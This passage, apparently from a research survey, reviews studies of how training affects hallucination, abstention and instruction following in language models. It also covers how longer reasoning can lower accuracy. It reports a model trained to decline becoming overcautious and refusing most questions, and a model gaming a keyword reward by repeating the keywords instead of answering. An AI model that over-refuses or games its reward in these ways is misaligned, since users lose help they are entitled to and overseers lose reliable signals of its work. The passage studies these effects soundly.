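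Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained on tool use. Telling it to use only tools it had explicitly been given lowered its hallucination rate only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tool and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one. Further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two responses, lowered the rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the reward for tool use fell from 0.45 to 0.34. DPO thus reversed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucinations but erased nearly half of the model's gain on the task.

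Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful, but they can't establish that from two remedies applied after training. Shi and colleagues got a better trade-off by mixing unsolvable problems into the training itself. Yin and colleagues did not try the equivalent, which would be to train on some tasks whose tools are missing.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

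Another approach changes the reward so that declining earns more than a wrong answer. A common version gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with *c* = 1. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this version with the ordinary reward and with their own method. The table shows their results for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, which also supplied the training data. The last two columns subtract *c* points for each wrong answer.

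| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right 1, all else 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Right 1, declined 0, wrong −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

The ordinary reward eliminated refusals, as expected from the arithmetic, but it also reduced wrong answers because the model learned to recall more. But in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had declined 32.5% of the questions before training, the same reward raised both right answers, from 23.0% to 37.0%, and wrong answers, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Whether rewarding accuracy alone produces more false statements therefore depends partly on how often the model declined to answer before training.

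Penalizing wrong answers made both models too cautious. After training, Qwen declined 83.0% of the questions and got only 11.9% right, about half as many as before. Gao and colleagues trace this to how GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. If twelve answers out of sixteen are wrong and four are refusals, each refusal has an advantage of +1.73, as large as that of a correct answer in the earlier example. Reducing the reward for declining doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. The model can learn to decline before it has learned which questions it could answer. Once it declines everything, all rewards are equal, so learning stops.

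KARL uses the other answers in a group to decide whether declining was appropriate. If at least one answer is right, a refusal gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, a refusal gets +1. In an initial phase, the model trains on some of the questions with the ordinary reward, so that it improves its recall before learning when to decline. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with KARL gave more right answers and less than a third as many wrong ones. On TriviaQA, which it hadn't trained on, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 8.6%, but right answers also fell, from 71.6% to 67.9%.

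The ordinary reward produced 13.6 points more right answers on Natural Questions than KARL did. On these figures, if a right answer scores 1 and declining scores 0, the ordinary reward is best when a wrong answer subtracts less than about 0.5. KARL is best when a wrong answer subtracts between about 0.5 and 1.5, and the fixed penalty is best between about 1.5 and 3. Above 3, a model that declined every question would score higher than all three.

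Other methods also adjust the reward for declining to the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed penalty because it sets the threshold at 50% for every question, and proposes a reward that falls from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. By its own formulas, though, declining is still favoured only when the chance of success is below 50%, so the new reward changes only the size of the incentive on either side of that threshold. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates the chance of success before this training begins, gives a larger reward for declining harder questions, and adjusts the reward if the agent declines too much or too little. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severe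 losses elsewhere, especially in larger models.

A reward of this kind builds one trade-off into the weights, but a doctor and a quiz player would want different ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to always answer and state its confidence. The reward includes a Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right a quarter of the time has an average penalty of 0.19 if it states 25% confidence and 0.75 if it claims certainty. Users can use the stated confidence to set their own threshold for accepting an answer.

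Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, instead put the scoring rule in the question. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a statement of how much credit declining would earn. Under the rule equivalent to *c* = 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for the other two. All four could therefore adjust how readily they answered, but not enough to avoid scoring below zero at *c* = 3 and *c* = 9, even though they were told the rule and could have scored zero by declining every question.

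## Following instructions about form: training on mathematics, and thinking before answering

A scoring rule in the prompt is one kind of instruction, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested only partly followed it. Most instructions are simpler, such as to answer in under 100 words, in French, in three bullet points or without commas. A model needs no special knowledge to follow them, and a short program can check whether it did. The best-known test of such instructions, IFEval, dates from 2023 and has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules drawn from 25 types.

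### Mathematics problems with rules attached

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a similar test, MathIF, from the problems that reasoning models are best at. It attaches rules to 420 mathematics problems, from school word problems to the AIME. The prompts are split evenly between those with one, two and three rules. The rules cover length, wording, format, and how a response must begin or end. A prompt might ask for a solution that contains no commas and finishes with the phrase "Any other questions?" Programs check whether a response follows the rules separately from whether its mathematics is correct.

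Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if a response keeps rule *i* and 0 if it breaks it. For a prompt with *n* rules,

strict score = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

soft score = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

A response that follows two of three rules scores 0 on the strict measure and 0.67 on the soft one. Of the 23 reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested, even the best, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in only 50.7% of prompts.

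To measure the effect of training, the researchers trained each of four pretrained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways. In fine-tuning, the models imitated about 18,000 correct chains of thought from QwQ-32B. In reinforcement learning, the models were trained with GRPO and rewarded for correct answers. One variant also gave a reward of 0.1 for putting the reasoning between special markers. No version rewarded a model for following a user's rules. The table shows the number of prompts, out of 420, on which each model followed every rule.

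| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL alone, markers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 | 32 |

Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 15.95% to 10.48% after reinforcement learning alone and to 7.86% after fine-tuning. Scores this low have a standard error near 1.5 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of a little over 2 points. The fall after fine-tuning is more than three and a half times that and almost certainly real, and the fall after reinforcement learning is 2.3 times that and probably real. None of the other three models lost more than nine prompts, or about one standard error, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost only two after reinforcement learning.

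Every result without the marker reward is below the model's starting score, so the effect may be general. But the evidence from the other three models is weak even when combined, because fine-tuning lowered their total score only from 122 prompts to 100, a drop of about one and a half standard errors.

Those three models also had low scores before training, so their scores could not fall much. Most scores after training were between 30 and 36 prompts, which may be close to what a model gets by ignoring the rules, since an ordinary solution often avoids a forbidden word or exceeds a minimum length by accident. The lowest scorer among the 23 released models, a small mathematics model, followed the rule in 19% of prompts that had one, but followed both rules in only 2% of prompts that had two. Only Qwen2.5-7B started well above the 30 to 36 range, so the evidence in this experiment that mathematics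 training harms instruction following comes mainly from one model.

The marker reward brought Qwen2.5-7B back up to 61 prompts, or 14.52%. It was given only for using the markers, so it can't have taught the model to follow rules directly. Fu and colleagues observe that released models without such markers generally follow rules worse than others of their size, perhaps because the reasoning and the answer run together. If a program checks everything the model wrote, a single comma in the working breaks a rule against commas. The recovery, at 1.8 standard errors, is less certain than the original loss, and the two Qwen2.5-Math models showed no such gain. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.8% on five mathematics tests with the marker reward and 28.4% without it.

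Chat models already follow instructions well, so they have more of this ability to lose when they are trained to reason. Fu and colleagues also ran IFEval on three chat models and on the reasoning models that other developers had made from them. Scores fell from 90.4% for Llama-3.3-70B to 78.7% for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 81.0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 58.0% for s1, and from 80.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 57.1% for OlympicCoder. These losses are far too large to be chance. All three reasoning models learned by imitating worked examples, like the two in *AbstentionBench* that abstained less than their chat versions. Here too, the largest losses followed this kind of fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

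Fu and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, but some of their evidence would look the same if there were no trade-off. They point out that in four models, responses that are correct and keep every rule are rarer than responses that manage only one of the two. Low success rates alone produce this pattern. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and kept every rule in 28% of prompts. If the two were unrelated, 9% of its responses would do both, 23% would only be correct and 19% would only keep the rules.

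Among the released models, those that solve more problems generally also keep more rules. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, is an exception. Without rules in the prompt, it solved 65% of the problems, compared with 71% for QwQ-32B. But it kept every rule in only 15% of prompts, compared with 40% for QwQ-32B. A model can evidently become good at competition mathematics and still follow instructions this poorly, but QwQ-32B's results show that this isn't inevitable.

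### Longer reasoning, and a reminder at the end

When Fu and colleagues sorted responses by the length of the chain of thought, they found that models followed fewer rules after longer reasoning. The difficulty of the problems could explain much of this. Qwen3-32B followed every rule on 73% of the school problems but on only 18% of the AIME problems, which usually take far more reasoning. The researchers therefore also lengthened a distilled 1.5B model's reasoning directly, by adding "Wait" as Zhao and colleagues did. On the school problems, the model's soft score fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight.

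They then ran reinforcement learning with four different limits on response length, starting from the same distilled model each time. A response that exceeded the limit received no reward, so a low limit taught the model to reason briefly.

| Longest response allowed | Strict score | Soft score | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
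| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

The strict score falls from 19.1% to 14.3% as the limit rises, though not at every step, and the total drop is just under two standard errors. The soft score falls at every step. With the lowest limit, both scores ended slightly higher than they started, so reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always reduce instruction following. But that model also became much worse at mathematics.

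Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's rules and the answer. To test this, they added "Wait" at the end of the chain of thought and then repeated the rules. Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, meaning it kept every rule in 65 more prompts. Its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, or 26 fewer problems solved. The rise is clearly real, but the fall is less certain, at about 1.9 standard errors.

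The reminder didn't change Qwen3-32B's weights, so the model must already have been able to follow many of the rules it broke. The reminder may have helped because it put the rules closer to the answer or because repeating them added emphasis. Stating the rules twice before the reasoning would have distinguished between these explanations. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the reminder raised the soft score by less than a point, while the share of correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

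### Asking ordinary models to reason first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt without changing the models' weights. They told models to think step by step about the rules before answering, and compared these answers with direct ones. Besides IFEval, they used ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 longer instructions whose parts can depend on one another. A response that fails one part of a ComplexBench instruction automatically fails any part that depends on it. The scores are the average share of rules that a response follows.

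| Model | IFEval, direct → reasoning first | ComplexBench, direct → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% → 59.0% | 55.8% → 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% → 77.3% | 66.8% → 60.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% → 40.7% | 36.0% → 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% → 79.5% | 67.5% → 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% → 90.2% | 69.8% → 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% → 84.3% | 71.2% → 71.1% |
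| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% → 56.4% | 60.4% → 58.3% |

Reasoning before answering raised the score in only one case, Mixtral on IFEval. But the large losses came from chat models prompted to reason. Models trained to reason scored about the same as their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and the two were within 0.1 points of each other on ComplexBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval and 69.0% on ComplexBench with its built-in thinking on, against 90.6% and 69.8% with it off. Differences this small could easily be chance. Llama-3-8B's 16-point drop, the paper's most striking result, is therefore poor evidence about models trained to reason.

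Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the outcome and found four recurring patterns, two of which were improvements. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. In one example, the user wanted a cover letter to end with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number when it answered directly and left it out when it reasoned first.

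In the other two patterns, reasoning did harm. In one, the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit. In the other, it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language. One prompt asked the model to repeat the request word for word and then write a hotel advertisement without commas. With reasoning, Claude repeated one sentence too many, and that sentence contained a comma.

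Another published failure is doubtful. The prompt asked for an Italian haiku without commas, and the poem Claude wrote after reasoning has none. Li and colleagues marked it as a failure because the reasoning contained commas. They say they scored only the answer, so it is unclear how many other failures came from the reasoning text. Any such cases would make reasoning look more harmful than it was.

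The paper's explanation for the harm is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Let *C* be the set of tokens in the prompt that state the rules, and let *a*ⱼ be the weight that token *j* receives at one layer and one step of the answer, averaged over the layer's attention heads. Constraint attention is the mean weight on those tokens:

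α = (1/|*C*|) Σ *a*ⱼ, summed over all *j* in *C*

Li and colleagues averaged α over the whole answer, with and without reasoning. In two small models, the average was usually lower with reasoning, which means that the answer drew less on the rules. The drop was larger on average when reasoning led the model to break a rule than when it corrected a violation.

Some drop in attention to the prompt is unavoidable, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens, each token would get 1%, and after 400 tokens of reasoning each would get 0.2%. The measure also leaves out attention to the model's own restatement of the rules in its reasoning. The contrast in attention between broken and fixed rules is better evidence, but it could be an effect of whatever went wrong rather than its cause.

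Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and its benefit, with correlations ranging from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and tests. If dilution caused the failures, longer reasoning should do more harm. The result therefore counts against the idea that distance from the rules is the problem, at least for the fairly short reasoning that a prompt produces.

Of the four remedies they tried, the most reliable was a classifier that chose when to reason. For each model, they trained a classifier on half of the prompts to predict whether reasoning would help, and tested it on the other half. Llama-3-8B scored 59.0% on IFEval when it always reasoned, 69.7% with the classifier, and 75.2% when it never reasoned. The classifier beat never reasoning for only three of the 13 models in the published IFEval results, and on ComplexBench the two approaches scored within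 a point of each other for most models, so the classifier mostly recovered accuracy that constant reasoning had lost. Letting the models decide whether to reason worked less well on IFEval, because they chose to reason too often.

Checking a finished draft helped more with simple rules. Li and colleagues gave each model back its reasoning and answer, and asked it to revise any answer that broke a rule. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 74.3% on IFEval, compared with 63.6% when it answered directly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1%. But the same step lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.

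### Which rules gain and which lose

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with their thinking mode on and off. Both modes used the same weights and task prompts, and the scoring program scored only the final answer, so the study avoided both the change of prompt and the doubt about scoring.

All five models did slightly worse with thinking on, losing 0.55 to 3.52 points on the strict score, but even the largest loss was less than two standard errors. Of four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent, three gained 1.5 to 3.3 points and one stayed level. These averages hide many changes in both directions on individual prompts. With thinking on, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 45 prompts it had failed with thinking off, and failed 64 it had passed. For the 14B model, the counts were 26 and 29. Almost any change to a model's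 input will flip some borderline cases, so the number of flips matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

Senthil Kumar found one by sorting the 25 types of rule by how thinking affected Qwen3's ability to follow them. The table shows the change in the share of rules followed, in percentage points.

| Group | Rules | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
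| Planning | Word count, letter frequency, number of highlighted sections, number of placeholders, first word of a given paragraph | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | All capitals, all lowercase, no commas, quotation marks around the response, exact closing phrase, repeating the request, two separate responses, a postscript, response language | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
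| Neutral | Eleven others, such as JSON format, forbidden words and number of bullet points | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The planning rules require the model to count or coordinate across the whole answer, and it can do that in a chain of thought. For most of the precision rules, one wrong character is enough to break the rule. The rules were grouped using the Qwen3 results, so the difference between the groups in Qwen3 partly reflects how they were chosen. The Hunyuan models provide a better test because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before looking at them. With thinking, all four Hunyuan models did better on the planning rules and worse on the precision rules.

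These results partly conflict with the patterns Li and colleagues described. In both studies, reasoning harmed compliance with rules about commas, capital letters and copying the request. But Li and colleagues say that reasoning helps with quotation marks and exact endings, while in Qwen3 both got worse. They also say that it harms compliance with word limits, while word counts improved in Qwen3. Reasoning on request may affect these rules differently from built-in thinking. However, rates for every type of rule are better evidence of what usually happens than examples picked out by reading.

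Much of the precision loss accompanies a change in answer length. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers with similar word counts, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. The obvious interpretation is that thinking sometimes leads to longer answers, which offer more chances to break a rule. Breaking some rules could also change the length, since a model that fails to repeat the request, or gives one response where the user wanted two, produces a shorter answer.

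When models break a rule after thinking, they usually seem to have addressed it in their reasoning but failed to follow it in the answer. Senthil Kumar used a search model to score how relevant each chain of thought was to the rule. For planning rules, the score was highest in the 39 cases where the model followed the rule with thinking off and broke it with thinking on. For precision rules, the average score was also slightly higher when the answer broke the rule.

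A further experiment suggests that some precision failures begin before the model writes any reasoning. Senthil Kumar took prompts on which turning thinking on made the model break a precision rule, and recorded the network's activations as it read them with thinking off. Inserting the activations from one layer into the run with thinking on restored compliance in 52% of 156 cases, for at least one choice of layer and component. Turning thinking on had therefore changed how the model processed the prompt. But the inserted activations may have worked partly by suppressing the thinking, so the reasoning could still have caused the failures. The reverse experiment, which used activations from the run with thinking on, restored compliance with planning rules in only 31% of 59 cases. That makes sense if the benefit for planning comes from the reasoning text itself.

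Thinking also has uneven effects in newer models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, where only the exact form of the output matters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off than on. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks that the model could already do almost perfectly.

### Rules about the reasoning itself

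Users sometimes want to control the chain of thought as well as the answer. They might want it in their own language so they can follow it, or short so that it costs less. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 mathematics and science questions, each with one of six rules. In one condition, the rule applied to the chain of thought. In the other, it applied to reasoning that the model had to write out in the visible response.

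Six open reasoning models followed instructions about form in 57.3% of visible responses on average, but in only 15.6% of chains of thought. Qwen3-235B scored highest on visible responses, at 78.7%, but only 25.0% on chains of thought. No model produced a chain of thought in JSON or entirely in capitals when asked to.

Even 15.6% overstates how often the models followed the instructions. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit so that about a fifth of ordinary chains of thought would meet it anyway. Of the 52 prompts that specified a language, 14 specified English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%, just below the lowest score on this rule.

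DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, used the right language every time. The language rule was the only one of the six that resembled something DeepSeek had rewarded in training.

When Kwon and colleagues told the models that their reasoning had broken the rule and let them try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Much of the gain came from the word-limit rule, and the second chain of thought was often shorter anyway. Fine-tuning worked somewhat better. After training on 238 examples with corrected reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The first drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

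### Rewarding the rules

If models neglect form because training doesn't reward it, developers can add a reward for it, as the developers of *Tulu 3* did. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8B version's score on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6% over its RLVR stage, while its IFEval score rose slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4%. The same stage lowered the model's willingness to abstain, which was not rewarded.

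However, high IFEval scores can be misleading. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that developers had trained their models on the same 25 types of rule that IFEval uses. The researchers wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added them to 300 real user requests to make a new test, IFBench. In July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

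The researchers then used GRPO to train the 8B *Tulu 3* model, from before its RLVR stage, on IFEval's rules and 29 other types of rule that aren't in IFBench. The reward depended only on whether a response followed the rules. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, so part of the skill carried over to new rules. GSM8K accuracy fell by only about a point. The same kind of training that seems to have weakened instruction following in Qwen2.5-7B can strengthen it when the reward depends on following the rules.

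This training lowered the general quality of the model's responses, because the reward did not depend on it. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures that quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one published example, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required the response to include certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords over and over instead of solving the problem.

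Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a reward model. A response that followed its rules earned an extra point if the reward model rated it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%, so the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on unfamiliar rules.

They also report that training with a chain of thought helps a model generalise to new rules. Pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the rules with reasoning, scored about 54% on IFBench. The 8B *Tulu 3* model and the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained without the special reasoning prompt, scored about 45%. The two groups also differed in their starting models and maximum response length, so the reasoning may not explain the gap.

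Leading models have since become much better at IFBench. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its general index because their scores on it had become too close to tell them apart. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 at 83.3%, with Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 just behind at 82.9%, a gap of about one prompt in 300. Grok 4.20 ran in its reasoning mode, so a model that reasons before answering can follow most unfamiliar rules about form. The rules may be less unfamiliar now, though, because they have been public since July 2025, along with a method for training on similar ones, and developers had already trained their models to do well on IFEval.

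## Simple questions that models get wrong by thinking longer

Some of the questions that models get wrong after long thinking are very simple. In one example from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), you have an apple and an orange of unknown varieties, and a friend gives you a riddle saying there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits you have, and the answer is two. Leading models of 2025 nearly always got such questions right with little or no thinking, but some began to make mistakes when they thought for longer. This fall in accuracy as reasoning gets longer is called inverse scaling in test-time compute.

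### Setting the length and leaving it free

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they prompted the Claude models and the open models to think for about 1,024 tokens, 2,048, and so on up to 16,384, adding in capital letters that the models must use all of them. They ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort instead. They also ran the Claude models with thinking switched off and the open models with an empty chain of thought. They ran every question three times at each budget, then compared the average accuracy at each budget with the average number of tokens the model used, which rose with the budget but did not match it closely.

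In the second setup, the researchers prompted the model to think step by step without specifying how long to reason. They sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by the length of their reasoning. Across all questions, they then calculated the accuracy of the answers with the shortest reasoning, the second-shortest, and so on.

### Counting to two

The counting test has 2,500 questions with one to five mathematical distractors and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead. The answer is always two.

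With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95% throughout, perhaps partly because it wrote much shorter chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear trend when the prompt set the length. When the length was free, its accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. (Gema and colleagues ran a compressed version of R1 that stores each weight in 4 bits, so the full model might do better.)

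One published failure comes from a prompt asking how many games you have if you have a board game and a video game. It includes a 13% chance that they were imported, along with the clues that you very probably have no more than 38 games and that the total is probably even. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, Opus 4 reached the correct answer, two, more than once in its reasoning but kept returning to the percentages. It then answered 26, because 13 × 2 is even and below 38. With thinking off, it answered correctly but still worked through the clues in its visible response, so this case compares long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none.

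When the distractor was code, Opus 4 fell from near-perfect accuracy to about 80% as its reasoning budget grew, while R1 barely changed. o3 improved with more effort, but it started so low that Opus 4 was still more accurate even at about 80%.

The subject of the distractor also mattered. When Gema and colleagues used distractors about philosophy, cognitive biases and AI alignment, accuracy fell by no more than about two points. One of these distractors was the statement that 90% of models agree with the user that the total is four, so a stray number alone is not enough to cause the mistake.

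Another 812 questions imitated famous puzzles. One gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often began by naming the famous puzzle and then applied the method for solving it. With a set reasoning budget, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so o3 answered the actual question instead.

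We would expect these mistakes under the heuristics reading. Nearly every number in a competition problem is meant to be used, so training on such problems could reward a habit of using all of them. But the experiment has no results from the same models before reasoning training, so it can't show where the habit came from.

The prompt may also cause part of the decline. A person told to spend an hour on a question about an apple and an orange would suspect a trick, and telling a model to use thousands of tokens might have the same effect. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a third prompt, which stated a budget but said that the model need not use all of it. On the questions with mathematical distractors, all three Claude models still got worse as the budget grew. On the questions with code, Opus 4 declined less than it had under the stricter prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 no longer got worse.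 The instruction to keep thinking therefore explains only part of the decline.

### Predicting a student's grade

In another task, the model predicts a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from survey data on the student's gender, stress level and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and other activities. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Sleep and stress are much weaker predictors.

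When Opus 4 had no examples to learn from, its grade predictions without thinking followed study time fairly closely. With larger thinking budgets, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. For one student with an actual grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without thinking, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In the longer chains of thought, the model dwelt on the student's nine hours of daily physical activity, which it took for exhausting athletic training.

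In all four student records that the paper prints, the hours add up to 24, so "physical activity" seems to be whatever was left of the day. Opus 4 couldn't have known this from a single record, and its inference would be sensible for a real athlete. But by thinking longer, it replaced a rough but sound rule (more study, better grades) with a detailed explanation that happened not to fit these data.

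All nine models predicted more accurately when they were given eight or sixteen examples of other students with their grades, and all except o3-mini stopped getting worse with longer thinking. The models improved mainly by finding a similar student among the examples.

This repair depends on having the right examples. Gema and colleagues made a version of the data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. When the examples came from the same group as the student in question, the models' typical error (root mean square) was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points. When the examples came from a different group, the error was 1.2 to 1.5 points, whether the models thought for 100 tokens or 20,000.

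### Logic puzzles, and what ranking can show

The results of the two setups differ most on logic puzzles, which describe five to eight people in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, drink and so on. The model has to work out from the clues who is where. When the prompt set how long to think, four of the nine models did better with longer thinking and the others showed no clear trend. When the models chose how long to think, all nine did worse in their longer answers.

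The next table counts models this way for every task, using the paper's classification. A model counts as worse or better if the confidence intervals did not overlap and either its accuracy changed by more than two points or its error on the grades changed by more than 0.05.

| Task | Length set by the prompt: worse / better / neither | Length left free: worse / better / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 / 3 / 3 | 7 / 0 / 2 |
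| Counting, code distractors | 3 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 / 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 / 8 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 / 4 / 5 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | 11 / 11 / 23 | 21 / 0 / 24 |

When the researchers set how long the models thought, longer thinking helped as often as it hurt, even though they had designed or chosen the tasks to reveal harm. Some of the gains came from thinking at all rather than from thinking longer. On the mathematical distractors, for example, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved between no thinking and short thinking, then levelled off. This doesn't explain the one-sided results in the last column.

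Question difficulty is the usual explanation when long reasoning and wrong answers go together. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controls for it by comparing each answer with the average for the same question. Ranking five answers to each question by length has a similar effect. Each question contributes one answer to each of the five length groups, so all the groups contain the same questions. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the decline in accuracy.

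Ranking does not, however, rule out that errors cause length. A model that takes a wrong turn may run into contradictions, go back and try again, and so write more. Suppose, with invented figures, that every attempt has a 20% chance of an early mistake that both lengthens the reasoning and ruins the answer, and that length has no effect of its own. The longest of five attempts is then right only if none of them contains the mistake:

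0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The shortest is wrong only if all five contain it, so it is right almost every time:

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

A graph of these results would show accuracy plunging from nearly 100% to 33%, although thinking for longer caused no errors at all.

*Re²* (2026) analyzed 128 answers to each problem and found that longer answers were less accurate, even when compared with shorter answers to the same problem. When the researchers read answers of different lengths, the long ones typically began with a serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong method, and the model rarely recovered from it.

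On one logic puzzle from Gema and colleagues, Opus 4's shortest attempt took 6,205 tokens and was right, while its longest took 21,774 and was wrong. In the long attempt, the model tried the correct arrangement but rejected it because the person in position 6 already had a hobby, although the clue was about that person's sport, and then kept searching. Gema and colleagues blame excessive self-doubt and unfocused exploration in the longer attempts, but a confusion like this one would produce both the extra searching and the wrong answer.

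Setting a budget avoids this problem because the researchers choose it before the model can go wrong. The best evidence that longer thinking itself does harm is therefore the three Claude models' decline on the counting questions, which appeared under a set budget. R1's fall from 70% to 30%, the paper's most dramatic figure, is much weaker evidence because it appeared only when answers were ranked.

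### Questions on which longer thinking did no harm

Gema and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four sets of school arithmetic problems, one of them with irrelevant details added. Accuracy hardly changed with the thinking budget, but the models used fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, less than on the counting questions, so the result doesn't show what much longer thinking would do. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy on easy questions stayed high at nearly every length, with a slight drop for unusually long answers.

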